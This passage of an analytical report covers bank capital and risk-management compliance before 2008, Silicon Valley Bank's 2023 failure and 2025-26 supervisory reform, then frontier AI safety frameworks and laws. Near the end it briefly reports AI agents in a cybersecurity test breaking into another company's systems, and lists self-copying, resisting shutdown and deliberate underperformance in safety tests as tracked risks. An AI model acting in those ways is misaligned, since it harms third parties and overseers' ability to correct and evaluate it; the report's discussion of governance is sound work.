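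This is the best statistical support for Walker's argument that banks under the same rules got different results because of how they were run. It also counts against a possibility Ellul and Yerramilli considered, that banks appoint risk managers "merely to satisfy bank supervisors" and give them no real power. If that fully explained the appointments, banks' scores on the index should have been unrelated to their results.

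But cautious banks may choose both strong risk officers and safer business, in which case the officers deserve less of the credit. Some evidence supports this. After the Russian financial crisis of 1998, banks that had suffered badly did not strengthen their risk functions more than others, and they scored lower on the index in later years. Ellul and Yerramilli also cite a study by Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz showing that the firms that did worst in 1998 were among the worst performers again in 2007 and 2008. A bank's appetite for risk seems to last a long time. Further tests suggested to Ellul and Yerramilli that changing appetites could not explain the whole link, but they say the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

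Banks with stronger risk functions at first appeared to own fewer privately issued mortgage securities, which would have tied the index directly to the crisis. But the difference largely disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli accounted for the disproportionately large holdings of the very largest banks.

The chief risk officer's reporting line may matter too. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied up to 372 American banks and found that those whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis. This fits Walker's recommendation that the officer be independent of the business units. The finding is only a correlation, though, and a board that wants to hear from its risk officer is probably unusual in other ways.

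### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made a better test possible because it forced some American banks to create risk functions they had not chosen to have. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. The deadlines were in 2015.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used this law to study 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. They first compared banks that had to make the change with covered banks that already complied in 2010. Both groups had lived through the same recovery and the same other reforms, so if share volatility fell more in the first group, only the difference could be due to the new committee or officer. The researchers also compared banks just above each size threshold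 with similar banks just below it.

Neither method showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk. The first method gave weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer increased it. Risk fell after the law passed, but as far as Balasubramanyan and colleagues could tell, these two requirements were not the cause.

This finding can be reconciled with Ellul and Yerramilli's because the two studies measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index is higher when a bank pays its risk officer well and puts experienced people on the committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly tested whether the office and the committee existed, because outsiders could not judge how well the people in them understood risk. A bank can comply with such a law by changing someone's job title. If banks did this, the study recorded box-ticking and the problem Walker foresaw when he warned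 against detailed governance rules.

A less cynical interpretation is that a new risk officer may have found little to change, because the banks near the thresholds were far smaller and simpler than UBS or RBS. The years after 2010 were also fairly calm, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's results were strongest during the crisis. Five calm years would not clearly show the benefit of an officer whose main value is preventing a disaster.

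*The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), by the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, examined the derivatives that the 157 largest American banks held between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to use older, safer kinds such as futures.

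Many of these banks had created the post after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, to show that they were complying with new laws and taking risk seriously. Pernell and colleagues think it backfired for two reasons. First, risk managers had lost influence during the 1990s boom and won it back by promising to maximize profit for a given amount of risk, so they favored derivatives. Second, other managers may have become less careful once a senior person was in charge of risk. Psychologists call this moral licensing, in which people feel freer to be less careful after doing something responsible.

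The second reason describes a shift of responsibility, but the holdings data do not show that one happened. Banks with a risk officer held more of certain derivatives, which would also be true if banks planning to expand in derivatives hired a risk officer first. Consistent with this, Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading had stronger risk functions. Derivatives holdings are also a poor measure of risk, since a bank can use a swap to reduce it. Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers too but got into much less trouble, which Pernell calls a puzzle.

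### What twenty risk professionals said

Statistics on job titles and capital ratios reveal little about what people in a bank thought they were doing. For *The 2007-09 Financial Crisis* (2010), Ashby, the critic of the Turner Review, confidentially interviewed 20 risk managers, finance directors and others about what had gone wrong.

Several described mechanisms much like Power's. The head of operational risk at a banking and insurance group said that people had concentrated on whether reports existed and arrived on time, rather than on what they contained. A consultant said of people in risk management, "They assume the process is going to protect them". Another head of operational risk had inherited a 76-page risk report in tiny type and cut it to 12 pages, but it still got little attention. People discussed it only after a further cut to three pages.

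A chief risk officer at an insurer compared the job to sitting in a room full of green, amber and red lights. Watching the lights was necessary, but it took all your time, and each light tracked a risk that somebody already knew about. This explains diverted effort more clearly than the official reviews did. Required measurements that need constant attention are enough to divert effort, even without a shortage of staff.

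Some interviewees also described how approval reassured firms, or at least how easy it was to get. A finance director recalled FSA supervisors who "come in with their checklists and tick everything off". They gave the firm a very good report but missed what the director thought was the real problem, the egos and personalities on the board. A non-executive director had watched an FSA team start with the overall risk rating it wanted for a firm and fill in three pages of boxes to produce it, so a board that took comfort from that rating would have been relying on a guess.

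Chief risk officers' complaints about their own profession suggest a somewhat different explanation. One admitted that risk staff often got things done by saying "we must do this, the regulator says we have to". Ashby concluded that many risk functions had a compliance culture that made it easier for the business to ignore them. On this account, compliance weakened the credibility of the people who were supposed to challenge those running the bank, rather than replacing the judgment of those running it.

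Other boards in the same industry asked good questions. At one building society, the directors considered buying mortgages from another lender and noticed that the seller's models priced high-risk borrowers the way their own models priced low-risk ones. The seller gave them an expected loss but could not justify it, so they declined. Other building societies bought similar mortgages. The society that declined also used models and had to satisfy the FSA with them, but its directors still checked the results against common sense.

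Ashby's interviews can help show how these mechanisms might work, but not estimate how common they were. About a third of the interviewees worked for insurers, and a few of the worst-hit firms refused to take part for legal reasons. Risk managers also had a motive to blame boards and regulators. One standard question was how much boards had relied on mathematical models, which may have encouraged interviewees to complain about the models.

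None of these studies used staffing records or diaries, which would be better evidence of diverted effort. Haldane and Madouros do show how much the work had grown. When Britain introduced regulatory reporting in 1974, a return might have around 150 entries, and by 2012 British banks had to fill in more than 7,500. A Bank of England official had warned about the original plan that "we may miss the wood from the trees". Haldane and Madouros suspect that this happened to supervisors before the crisis, because monitoring many small risks made them overlook the fatal ones. They argue partly by analogy with doctors who prescribe too many drugs or send too many patients to hospital because they fear a misdiagnosis or a lawsuit. The analogy is reasonable, but growth in paperwork does not prove that it displaced anyone's judgment.

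### Pay and the expectation of rescue

The most popular rival explanation is that bankers understood the risks and took them anyway because they kept the bonuses and other people bore the losses. Ashby heard about a senior banker who was asked how their division would meet its very aggressive targets and answered, "I get paid regardless". The division later lost more than $20 billion.

If chief executives' pay drove the risk-taking, tail risk should have been higher at banks where the chief executive gained more from a volatile share price. Ellul and Yerramilli found this in a raw comparison, but the link disappeared once they accounted for the bank's size, business and other characteristics. Most of Ashby's interviewees also ranked pay below culture, communication and the capital rules as a cause, though none doubted that badly designed bonuses had contributed.

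This weakens the explanation but does not rule it out. Ellul and Yerramilli could measure how strongly pay rewarded risk-taking only for chief executives, and only at the larger banks in their sample. The UBS desk that lost $21.7 billion had about 40 people, whose bonuses would not appear in such data. Turner noted that chief executives at Lehman Brothers and elsewhere lost their fortunes, but those losses are not evidence about traders' incentives either.

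The explanation that banks expected a rescue is harder to test, because no bank writes down that it expects one. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the very largest banks had more tail risk than their other characteristics would predict, as they would if they counted on a government rescue. But the largest banks were also the most complex, which could produce the same pattern. These findings also don't show whether the capital rules contributed. A bank that counts on a rescue may not care whether complying with the rules makes it safe.

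### A mistake that nearly everyone made

Perhaps most banks did exercise judgment but made the same mistake. They estimated risk from recent history, which was good, and so neglected an event that seemed very unlikely. Ashby's interviewees described a general belief, encouraged by governments, that the boom would last, and strong pressure to copy competitors. One finance director said firms had asked what would happen if their own investments went wrong, but not if every other bank had the same problem at the same time.

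Investors seem to have made the same mistake. Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues found that investors hardly distinguished between banks with strong and weak capital before the crisis, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with strong risk functions had higher share returns only in 2007 and 2008. Investors did not have to comply with capital rules, so compliance cannot have displaced their judgment, although they may have relied on the banks' published ratios.

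Ellul and Yerramilli think the differences between banks cast doubt on the idea that the crisis was a "hundred year flood" that hit everyone alike. Ashby likewise points to HSBC and Goldman Sachs as firms that saw trouble coming and cut their exposure. They are right that banks differed, but if a much stronger risk function went with tail risk only about 11% lower during the crisis, a bank with a very good one still faced most of the danger that an average bank did. Shared error, or the collapse of markets that all banks depended on, probably explains more of the total damage than how individual banks treated compliance.

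Shared error and reliance on a proxy are not fully separate, however, because banks that all look at the same required measure will tend to miss the same things. Rules that pushed banks toward similar models could therefore have contributed to the shared error, as Daníelsson and colleagues had warned in 2001.

### When the bank's own model becomes the rule

Another explanation is that regulators were at fault for handing the job of measuring risk to the banks. Haldane and Madouros make this case, noting that Basel I was meant as a backstop to a bank's own assessment of its risks, not a replacement for it. Once regulators accepted banks' VaR models in 1996, and later their credit models, the same calculation served as both the bank's commercial judgment of risk and the regulator's.

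That removes a useful check. Suppose a bank's model puts the capital needed for a loan at £1, while a fixed rule requires £4. The rule may be crude, but the gap gives a director a reason to ask questions. If the regulator adopts the bank's model, both figures are £1 and there is no gap to ask about. When the compliance department then reports that the bank has more capital than the rules require, it is repeating the bank's own view of its risk with the regulator's approval. People at the bank still judge risk, but they have nothing independent to test their judgment against.

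The German loan data show that something like this can happen, since banks' estimates became less reliable once capital requirements depended on them. But the credit models came too late to explain most of the losses in 2007 and 2008, and the VaR models explain only part of them. A bank could also choose to form its view of the risks separately from the required calculations, as Goethebank did in Mikes's study.

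Demirgüç-Kunt concluded that regulators should add a minimum leverage ratio, and questioned how much they should rely on risk-weighted capital. Haldane and Madouros went further and suggested removing internal models from the rules. However, simple risk weights did help to identify which small American banks would fail, which is a reason for some caution.

### The evidence for each mechanism

The table combines these studies with the arbitrage research, Mikes's fieldwork and the inquiries. Almost all the statistical findings are correlations. The main exceptions are the German loan study and the study of the Dodd-Frank requirements, which both used a rule change to get closer to identifying cause and effect.

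| Mechanism | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on a proxy | Risk-weighted ratios did not separate large banks that failed from survivors; UBS staff trusted VaR and credit ratings enough to seek higher limits | A ratio can miss risk without anyone believing in it; RBS treated capital mainly as a cost | Strong that the measures missed the risk; moderate that bankers trusted them |
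| Comfort from approval | RBS's directors took comfort from other authorities' oversight of ABN AMRO; Northern Rock raised its dividend after the FSA approved its models | Ambition and past success also explain the RBS bid; a lower requirement frees capital whatever directors believe | Moderate, from very few cases |
| Diversion of effort | The FSA dropped work on liquidity partly because of Basel II; Ashby's interviewees described required measurements absorbing attention | Goethebank met the same demands and kept time for judgment; no study measured how bank staff spent their time | Moderate for the FSA; weak for banks |
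| Documentation in place of analysis | RBS's risk committee favored approving policies; Ashby's interviewees described a focus on producing reports; legally required risk committees had no measurable effect | Ellul and Yerramilli linked stronger risk functions to lower tail risk, so they were not all for show | Moderate that it happened; weak that it caused failures |
| Designing to the rule | Banks with less capital sponsored more conduits, but only of the kind that saved capital; German banks' risk estimates fell when capital depended on them | Some of these banks also misjudged the assets, so they were not simply exploiting a known danger | Strong |
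| Shift of responsibility | At UBS, traders relied on risk controllers, who relied on rating agencies; banks with chief risk officers held more risky derivatives | Banks may have hired risk officers because they planned to trade more; Canadian banks had them and avoided similar trouble | Moderate in single cases; weak in the statistics |

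## 2010 to 2026: new rules, the failures of 2023 and the dispute over process

Regulators responded to the crisis mainly by adding requirements that a bank could not lower by adjusting its own models. The leverage ratio, liquidity requirements and supervisor-run stress tests targeted banks that relied on risk-weighted capital or designed their business around it. Britain's Senior Managers Regime targeted the shift of responsibility. These reforms were not meant to reduce compliance work, and together they added a good deal of it.

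### Four reforms

Basel III introduced a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. When the small bank at the start of this report swapped its loans for assets with a lower risk weight, its risk-weighted ratio more than doubled, but its leverage ratio would have stayed at 4%. That ratio still meets the Basel III minimum, although Haldane and Madouros had estimated that guarding against failure in 2008 took a ratio above 7%.

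They had also suggested that a leverage rule might push banks toward riskier assets. Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found that European banks with low leverage ratios moved somewhat into riskier assets once the rule was coming. These banks also raised capital, and the extra capital outweighed the extra risk. This evidence suggests that the leverage rule works as a backstop, though banks still respond to it by looking for risks it doesn't measure.

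The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Regulators set the assumed withdrawal rate for each kind of funding. If all 30 of the small bank's short-term borrowing fell due within the month and no lender renewed, it would need 30 of liquid assets, but it has 10. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, limits how far a bank can fund long-term assets with short-term money. Rules like these would have forced Northern Rock to change its business.

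Credit Suisse met the new rules in March 2023, with a common equity ratio of about 14% and roughly one and a half times the required liquid assets. On March 15 the Swiss central bank and the Swiss supervisor announced that it satisfied the capital and liquidity requirements for the country's most important banks. Four days later, with customers still withdrawing money, it agreed to a takeover by UBS. The case looks a lot like that of Bear Stearns fifteen years earlier, although the rules were now stricter.

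In a supervisor-run stress test, the supervisor chooses the scenario and estimates each bank's losses. This addresses the weakness in Northern Rock's own tests, which left out a closure of all its funding markets. Based on the first big American test, in 2009, the authorities told ten of the 19 largest banking groups to raise about $75 billion. Large banks later survived the 2020 recession, but governments supported borrowers so heavily that this is weak evidence that the tests worked. A test also covers only the scenario chosen. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank and a major bank supervisor, built its severe scenario for 2022 around a deep recession with short-term interest rates near zero, so a bank that stood to lose from rising rates could have passed.

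Under the Senior Managers Regime, in force since March 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has a written statement of their responsibilities. Regulators can penalize a manager whose area breaks the rules if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's own 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behavior, but firms have an incentive to tell their regulator this. A small case from 2023 is better evidence, because it shows a manager being held personally responsible. The regulator fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a botched move to a new computer system, finding that he had not made sure the bank properly checked its supplier's assurances. No large British bank has failed since 2016, so nobody knows whether the regime makes executives think harder about risks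 that could make a bank fail.

### Did reform produce more documents?

Managers who may have to prove that they took reasonable steps have good reason to keep records of them. *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations* (2013), by Power, Ashby and Tommaso Palermo, examined an earlier round of reform and drew on interviews with senior risk staff at banks and insurers. Regulators wanted firms to improve their risk culture, meaning the habits and attitudes that staff bring to risk. Firms responded with change programs, new oversight bodies and more documentation, and regulators' expectations shaped much of this work.

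Power's theory predicts this result, but Power and Ashby had both argued along these lines before, so it would be more convincing from other researchers. The study also did not count hours or pages. A firm can write more and also think more, and interviews with risk staff are not a good way to tell whether the writing has displaced thinking. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed published examiners' letters and quoted the bank's internal papers, which provided more direct evidence.

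### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. Its parent group's assets grew 271% in the three years to the end of 2021, while the American banking industry's grew 29%, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review. SVB put much of the new money into long-term, government-backed mortgage securities, which were almost certain to pay in full but would lose market value if interest rates rose. About 94% of the deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

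By the end of 2022, securities made up 55% of SVB's $212 billion in assets. The bank had classed 78% of them, or about $91 billion, as held to maturity, which let it keep them in the accounts at cost. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so each rise of one percentage point in interest rates would cut their market value by roughly 6.2%, or about $5.6 billion. Long-term rates rose more than two points during 2022. None of this loss reduced SVB's capital ratio. The bank reported common equity of 12% of risk-weighted assets, compared with 10% at similar banks.

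On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together, the withdrawals would have been about 85% of all deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

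SVB had a measure that showed the danger, economic value of equity. This is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes, and a bank can recalculate it for a jump in interest rates. SVB had broken its own limits on this measure on and off since 2017. The board's risk committee heard about the breaches, but the review found no evidence that the full board did. The board's official statement of how much risk it would accept used only a different measure, the effect of interest rates on income over the next year. By that measure, higher rates had long appeared to be good for the bank.

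According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, SVB's managers responded to a breach in April 2022 by assuming, on thin evidence, that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This made the bank look less exposed to rising rates. For a bank with $100 of assets at a duration of four years and $92 of deposits at one year, a one-point rise in rates reduces the value of the assets by $4 and the value of the deposits by 92 cents, so equity falls by about $3.10. If the bank assumes that the deposits have a duration of three years, the calculated loss is only about $1.20, even though its assets and deposits are the same. Between March and July 2022 SVB also removed its hedges against rising rates, because managers were more worried about what falling rates would do to profits.

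They treated liquidity much the same way. From July 2022 a regulation required SVB to hold enough liquid assets to pass its own 30-day stress test, but the bank repeatedly failed it. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. Managers started to arrange more borrowing, and in October they also changed two sets of assumptions, which cut the requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they made the changes. The limit on economic value was the bank's own, and people at SVB treated it as other banks had treated capital rules, so this habit can develop without a regulator.

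### What the findings and the rules covered

According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, SVB had 31 open supervisory findings (written demands to fix a problem) when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The review states that the board often treated resolving them as "a compliance exercise rather than a critical risk-management issue".

That is firmer than anything Walker wrote about boards in 2009, and documents support it. Banks above $100 billion in assets face stricter standards, and SVB had been preparing for them since 2020 with the help of consultants. Its preparation program missed fundamental weaknesses until examiners began to point them out in late 2021. A board paper of August 2022, two years into the work, still listed gaps. The reviewers thought such papers dealt with satisfying the standards and the examiners rather than with the bank's actual risks.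 But I would expect a paper about supervisory findings to read that way at any bank, and the Fed had its own reasons to stress the board's failings.

The Fed's examiners had relied on a proxy too. They rated SVB's liquidity "Strong" in May 2021. One of their usual measures was the share of assets funded by core deposits, which counted large uninsured accounts as stable. In 2022 they postponed an examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* records that in June 2022 the Fed's own analysts put SVB on a list of banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital.

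When SVB failed, it was not yet subject to the post-crisis liquidity coverage ratio or net stable funding ratio, and its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. Congress had raised the size at which strict standards begin in 2018, and in 2019 the Fed had relaxed the rules for banks of SVB's size and given growing banks long transition periods. The Fed estimates that under the earlier rules SVB would have been 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Its regulatory capital would have been $1.9 billion lower.

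The earlier rules probably would not have saved the bank once the run began. Filling a 9% gap would not have covered withdrawals of $140 billion in two days, and the old capital rule also ignored losses on securities held to maturity. The better argument for those rules is that a visible shortfall might have forced SVB to change course months earlier. However, according to the review, SVB might have limited its growth to stay below the thresholds.

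### A plainer failure than 2008

SVB mostly failed for simpler reasons than the banks of 2008. Bear Stearns and Northern Rock passed the tests that applied to them. SVB was failing its own stress test, had exceeded its interest rate limits for years and appears to have breached the liquidity regulation. Even someone who took compliance as evidence of safety should have been alarmed. SVB paid its managers bonuses for short-term earnings and returns, with no measure of risk in the formula, and they protected short-term earnings.

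Some of the pre-2008 pattern recurred. The 12% capital ratio was accurate but irrelevant, and managers changed how they measured risk when they should have changed the balance sheet. Like the FSA at RBS and the SEC at Bear Stearns, the Fed saw a serious weakness and did not make the bank fix it.

People disagree about why the Fed was slow. Its 2023 review partly blames a softer approach to supervision after 2018. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020. Examiners then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, and SVB failed before they delivered it.

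Newell (2023), in *Testimony of Jeremy R. Newell*, told Congress that examiners had been assertive about the wrong things. Newell is a banking lawyer and a fellow of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, but testified in a personal capacity. By Newell's count, six of the 31 findings at SVB concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rates, while 13 concerned information technology and security. Even the liquidity findings were mostly about how SVB measured and managed the risk rather than how much it carried. Newell argued that a long list with no clear order of importance probably distracted the bank's managers while the real danger grew.

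The last point is Newell's strongest, because the Fed's review supports it. In early 2023 examiners were still raising concerns about the bank's liquidity practices but not about its actual liquidity. The count of findings is weaker evidence, because thirteen findings on technology may have taken less time than one on liquidity. Newell acknowledges that the Fed had not published the documents that would settle the question. Both accounts can be right, since examiners can spend too long on procedure and then hesitate over important problems.

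### The change of direction in 2025 and 2026

Newell's view became policy under Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision since 2025. In a statement of operating principles dated October 29, 2025, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks rather than on "processes, procedures and documentation" that pose no threat to a bank's safety. The Fed published the statement on November 18, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed releases new principles for bank supervision* (2025).

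An expanded version, *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), replaced it on April 21, 2026. Under this version, staff should issue a formal finding on safety grounds only where a deficiency creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already done significant harm. They need enough evidence to show that their estimate is plausible. For lesser problems, they should issue a nonbinding observation. Reviews that compare several large banks now need special approval, and examiners should normally accept the word of internal auditors that their bank has fixed a problem.

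The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, went further and wrote a binding rule. They proposed it in October 2025 and issued the final version on August 27, 2026, and it took effect on November 2. It defines an "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many orders against banks. According to the Federal Register (2026), the practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also either have already harmed the bank or be likely, if continued, to materially harm the bank's finances or pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) explains that the Fed did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance.

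Supporters of the rule argue that examiners' findings divert banks' effort. One told the agencies that a high percentage of findings concern nonfinancial risks and that bank staff spend more and more time on examiners' demands. Others expected a clear standard to help banks decide what to fix first and challenge bad findings. The American Action Forum also favors tying findings to material risk, but warns that little may change unless supervisors change their habits. Supporters can find some support in criticism from 2009, when Turner complained about the FSA's focus on procedures and a report for the New York Fed, which Newell quotes, reached a similar conclusion. Under the rule, examiners can still make observations about procedures, and can act formally when a weak procedure meets the test.

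Critics reply that poor procedures are often the first visible sign of financial trouble, and that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will usually be too late. They also fear that banks will improve their results at the expense of their controls. The agencies answered that the critics had not shown a link between procedures and later losses, and that the claim did not match the agencies' own experience. They considered looser wording, such as "reasonably foreseeable" harm, but kept "likely".

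The critics' strongest argument concerns rare disasters. If a way of funding a bank has a 5% chance each year of destroying it, the chance of disaster is 40% over ten years and passes 50% only in the fourteenth year. Some commenters asked the agencies to state the period over which harm must be likely, because the choice of period can determine whether a practice meets the test. In 2006 it would have been hard to call Northern Rock's dependence on funding markets likely to do harm, since those markets had never all closed at once. Supporters can fairly say that the FSA's broader powers did not help in that case, because nobody used them.

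The two parts of the change seem to me to work against each other. Telling examiners to look at the balance sheet before the paperwork should reduce documentation for its own sake, and it might have brought forward the interest rate examination at SVB. But requiring more proof could make examiners even slower to act on dangers they have already seen. That added delay may be small if, as Newell expects, having fewer findings makes the serious ones stand out. The rule has been in force for only about a month, so there is no evidence yet of either effect.

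The reliance on internal auditors also deserves some suspicion, because the SEC let investment banks' own auditors carry out critical checks before 2008. But the Fed makes an exception where internal audit is ineffective, and it had criticized SVB's internal audit as early as November 2021.

Bowman has also reopened the SVB case, and the Fed hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to conduct a new review. The firm's page on the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope. Bowman had already said that the Fed was "distracted" and took its "eye off the ball", according to American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*. In a February letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and colleagues suspected an attempt to shift blame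 from the deregulation that Bowman had voted for. A June letter on the Senate Banking Committee's site (2026) objected that the firm had ties to Randal Quarles, who led the 2019 changes at the Fed.

In September Bowman said that the preliminary results supported her plans for new reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). On November 25 she said that supervisors had identified SVB's vulnerabilities before the failure but had not dealt with them in time (EconoTimes, 2026, *Fed's Bowman calls for faster action on bank supervision risks*). If so, distraction cannot be the whole explanation, because the examiners had found the problem. Bowman concludes that supervisors should act sooner, and her critics agree. The two sides disagree about whether examiners will be able to do so if they must first show a significant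 probability of significant harm.

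## 2023 to 2026: what frontier AI developers can now be said to comply with

A bank fails a test set by others if its capital falls below 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Frontier AI developers face few such tests. As of December 2026, a developer can violate its own safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It can also break one of the new laws, which mostly require it to have such a framework and follow it. A developer can do badly in an outside test, but none of these laws requires a public body to approve a model before release.

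### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). Other developers wrote their own policies. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, lists features that these policies share in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including conditions for halting development and rules on when to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is worth following step by step because one of the company's models reached the framework's highest level in 2026.

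OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, if the harm would be new and hard to reverse, and if OpenAI can measure the capability. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Others go on a research list without thresholds, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, or to underperform on purpose in a safety test. A severe danger can therefore be left off the main list because nobody yet knows how to measure it.

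Each tracked area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, which the framework describes as proxies for the thresholds. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers both the scores and how reliable the tests are. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as attempts by human experts to draw out the capability.

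A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A safeguards report lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The group then judges whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the framework does not quantify. OpenAI's executives make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

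The April 2025 text has only a stopgap for Critical models, which is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 7, 2026, it concluded that a model called Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a two-week pause in some training, tighter isolation and monitoring, and a plan to revise the framework. The pause followed a separate incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems.

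OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the final classification. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

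Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it into helping, compared with 59% for an earlier model. Filters and monitors back up these refusals, so the remaining 8.5% is not the share of real attacks that would succeed. OpenAI announced on September 1 that the safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later but limited its most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group.

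OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and accepted the remaining risk. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which advocates a public registry of AI capabilities, credited the company with disclosing facts against its own interest. But it pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether "Critical" matches a level on any other developer's scale.

A developer can also relax its own safety standards. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

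Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with competition differently. Before February 2026, the policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stop and others do not, the least careful will set the pace of development. That may well be right, but the change also leaves Anthropic with fewer commitments that it could break.

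Some of the ways a developer can still fail to comply are minor. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. The July 2026 version is the ninth in less than three years.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the Illinois law as largely tracking the other two. Under all three, a large developer must publish and follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on its new models and tell the state about serious safety incidents. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of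 risk or a minimum strength for safeguards.

The Illinois law is the most demanding. The framework must cover how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its models, governs itself and uses outside evaluators. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. A developer could therefore weaken its framework and stay within the law if it explained why. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

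According to the law firm Akerman, California and New York have no clear way yet to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo an independent audit every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, and the fee cannot depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied".

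Suppose one developer promises ten tests for each model and runs nine, while another promises five and runs all five. The second has the better compliance record, though it has tested less. A compliance audit would still be useful, because it could expose a company that publishes a strict policy and ignores it. But directors could not learn from the audit whether the policy was strict enough.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI prescribes more. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code names four dangers to assess: large cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control over a model. It prescribes much of the assessment, but the developer has to define levels of risk, decide which are acceptable and justify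 the decision.

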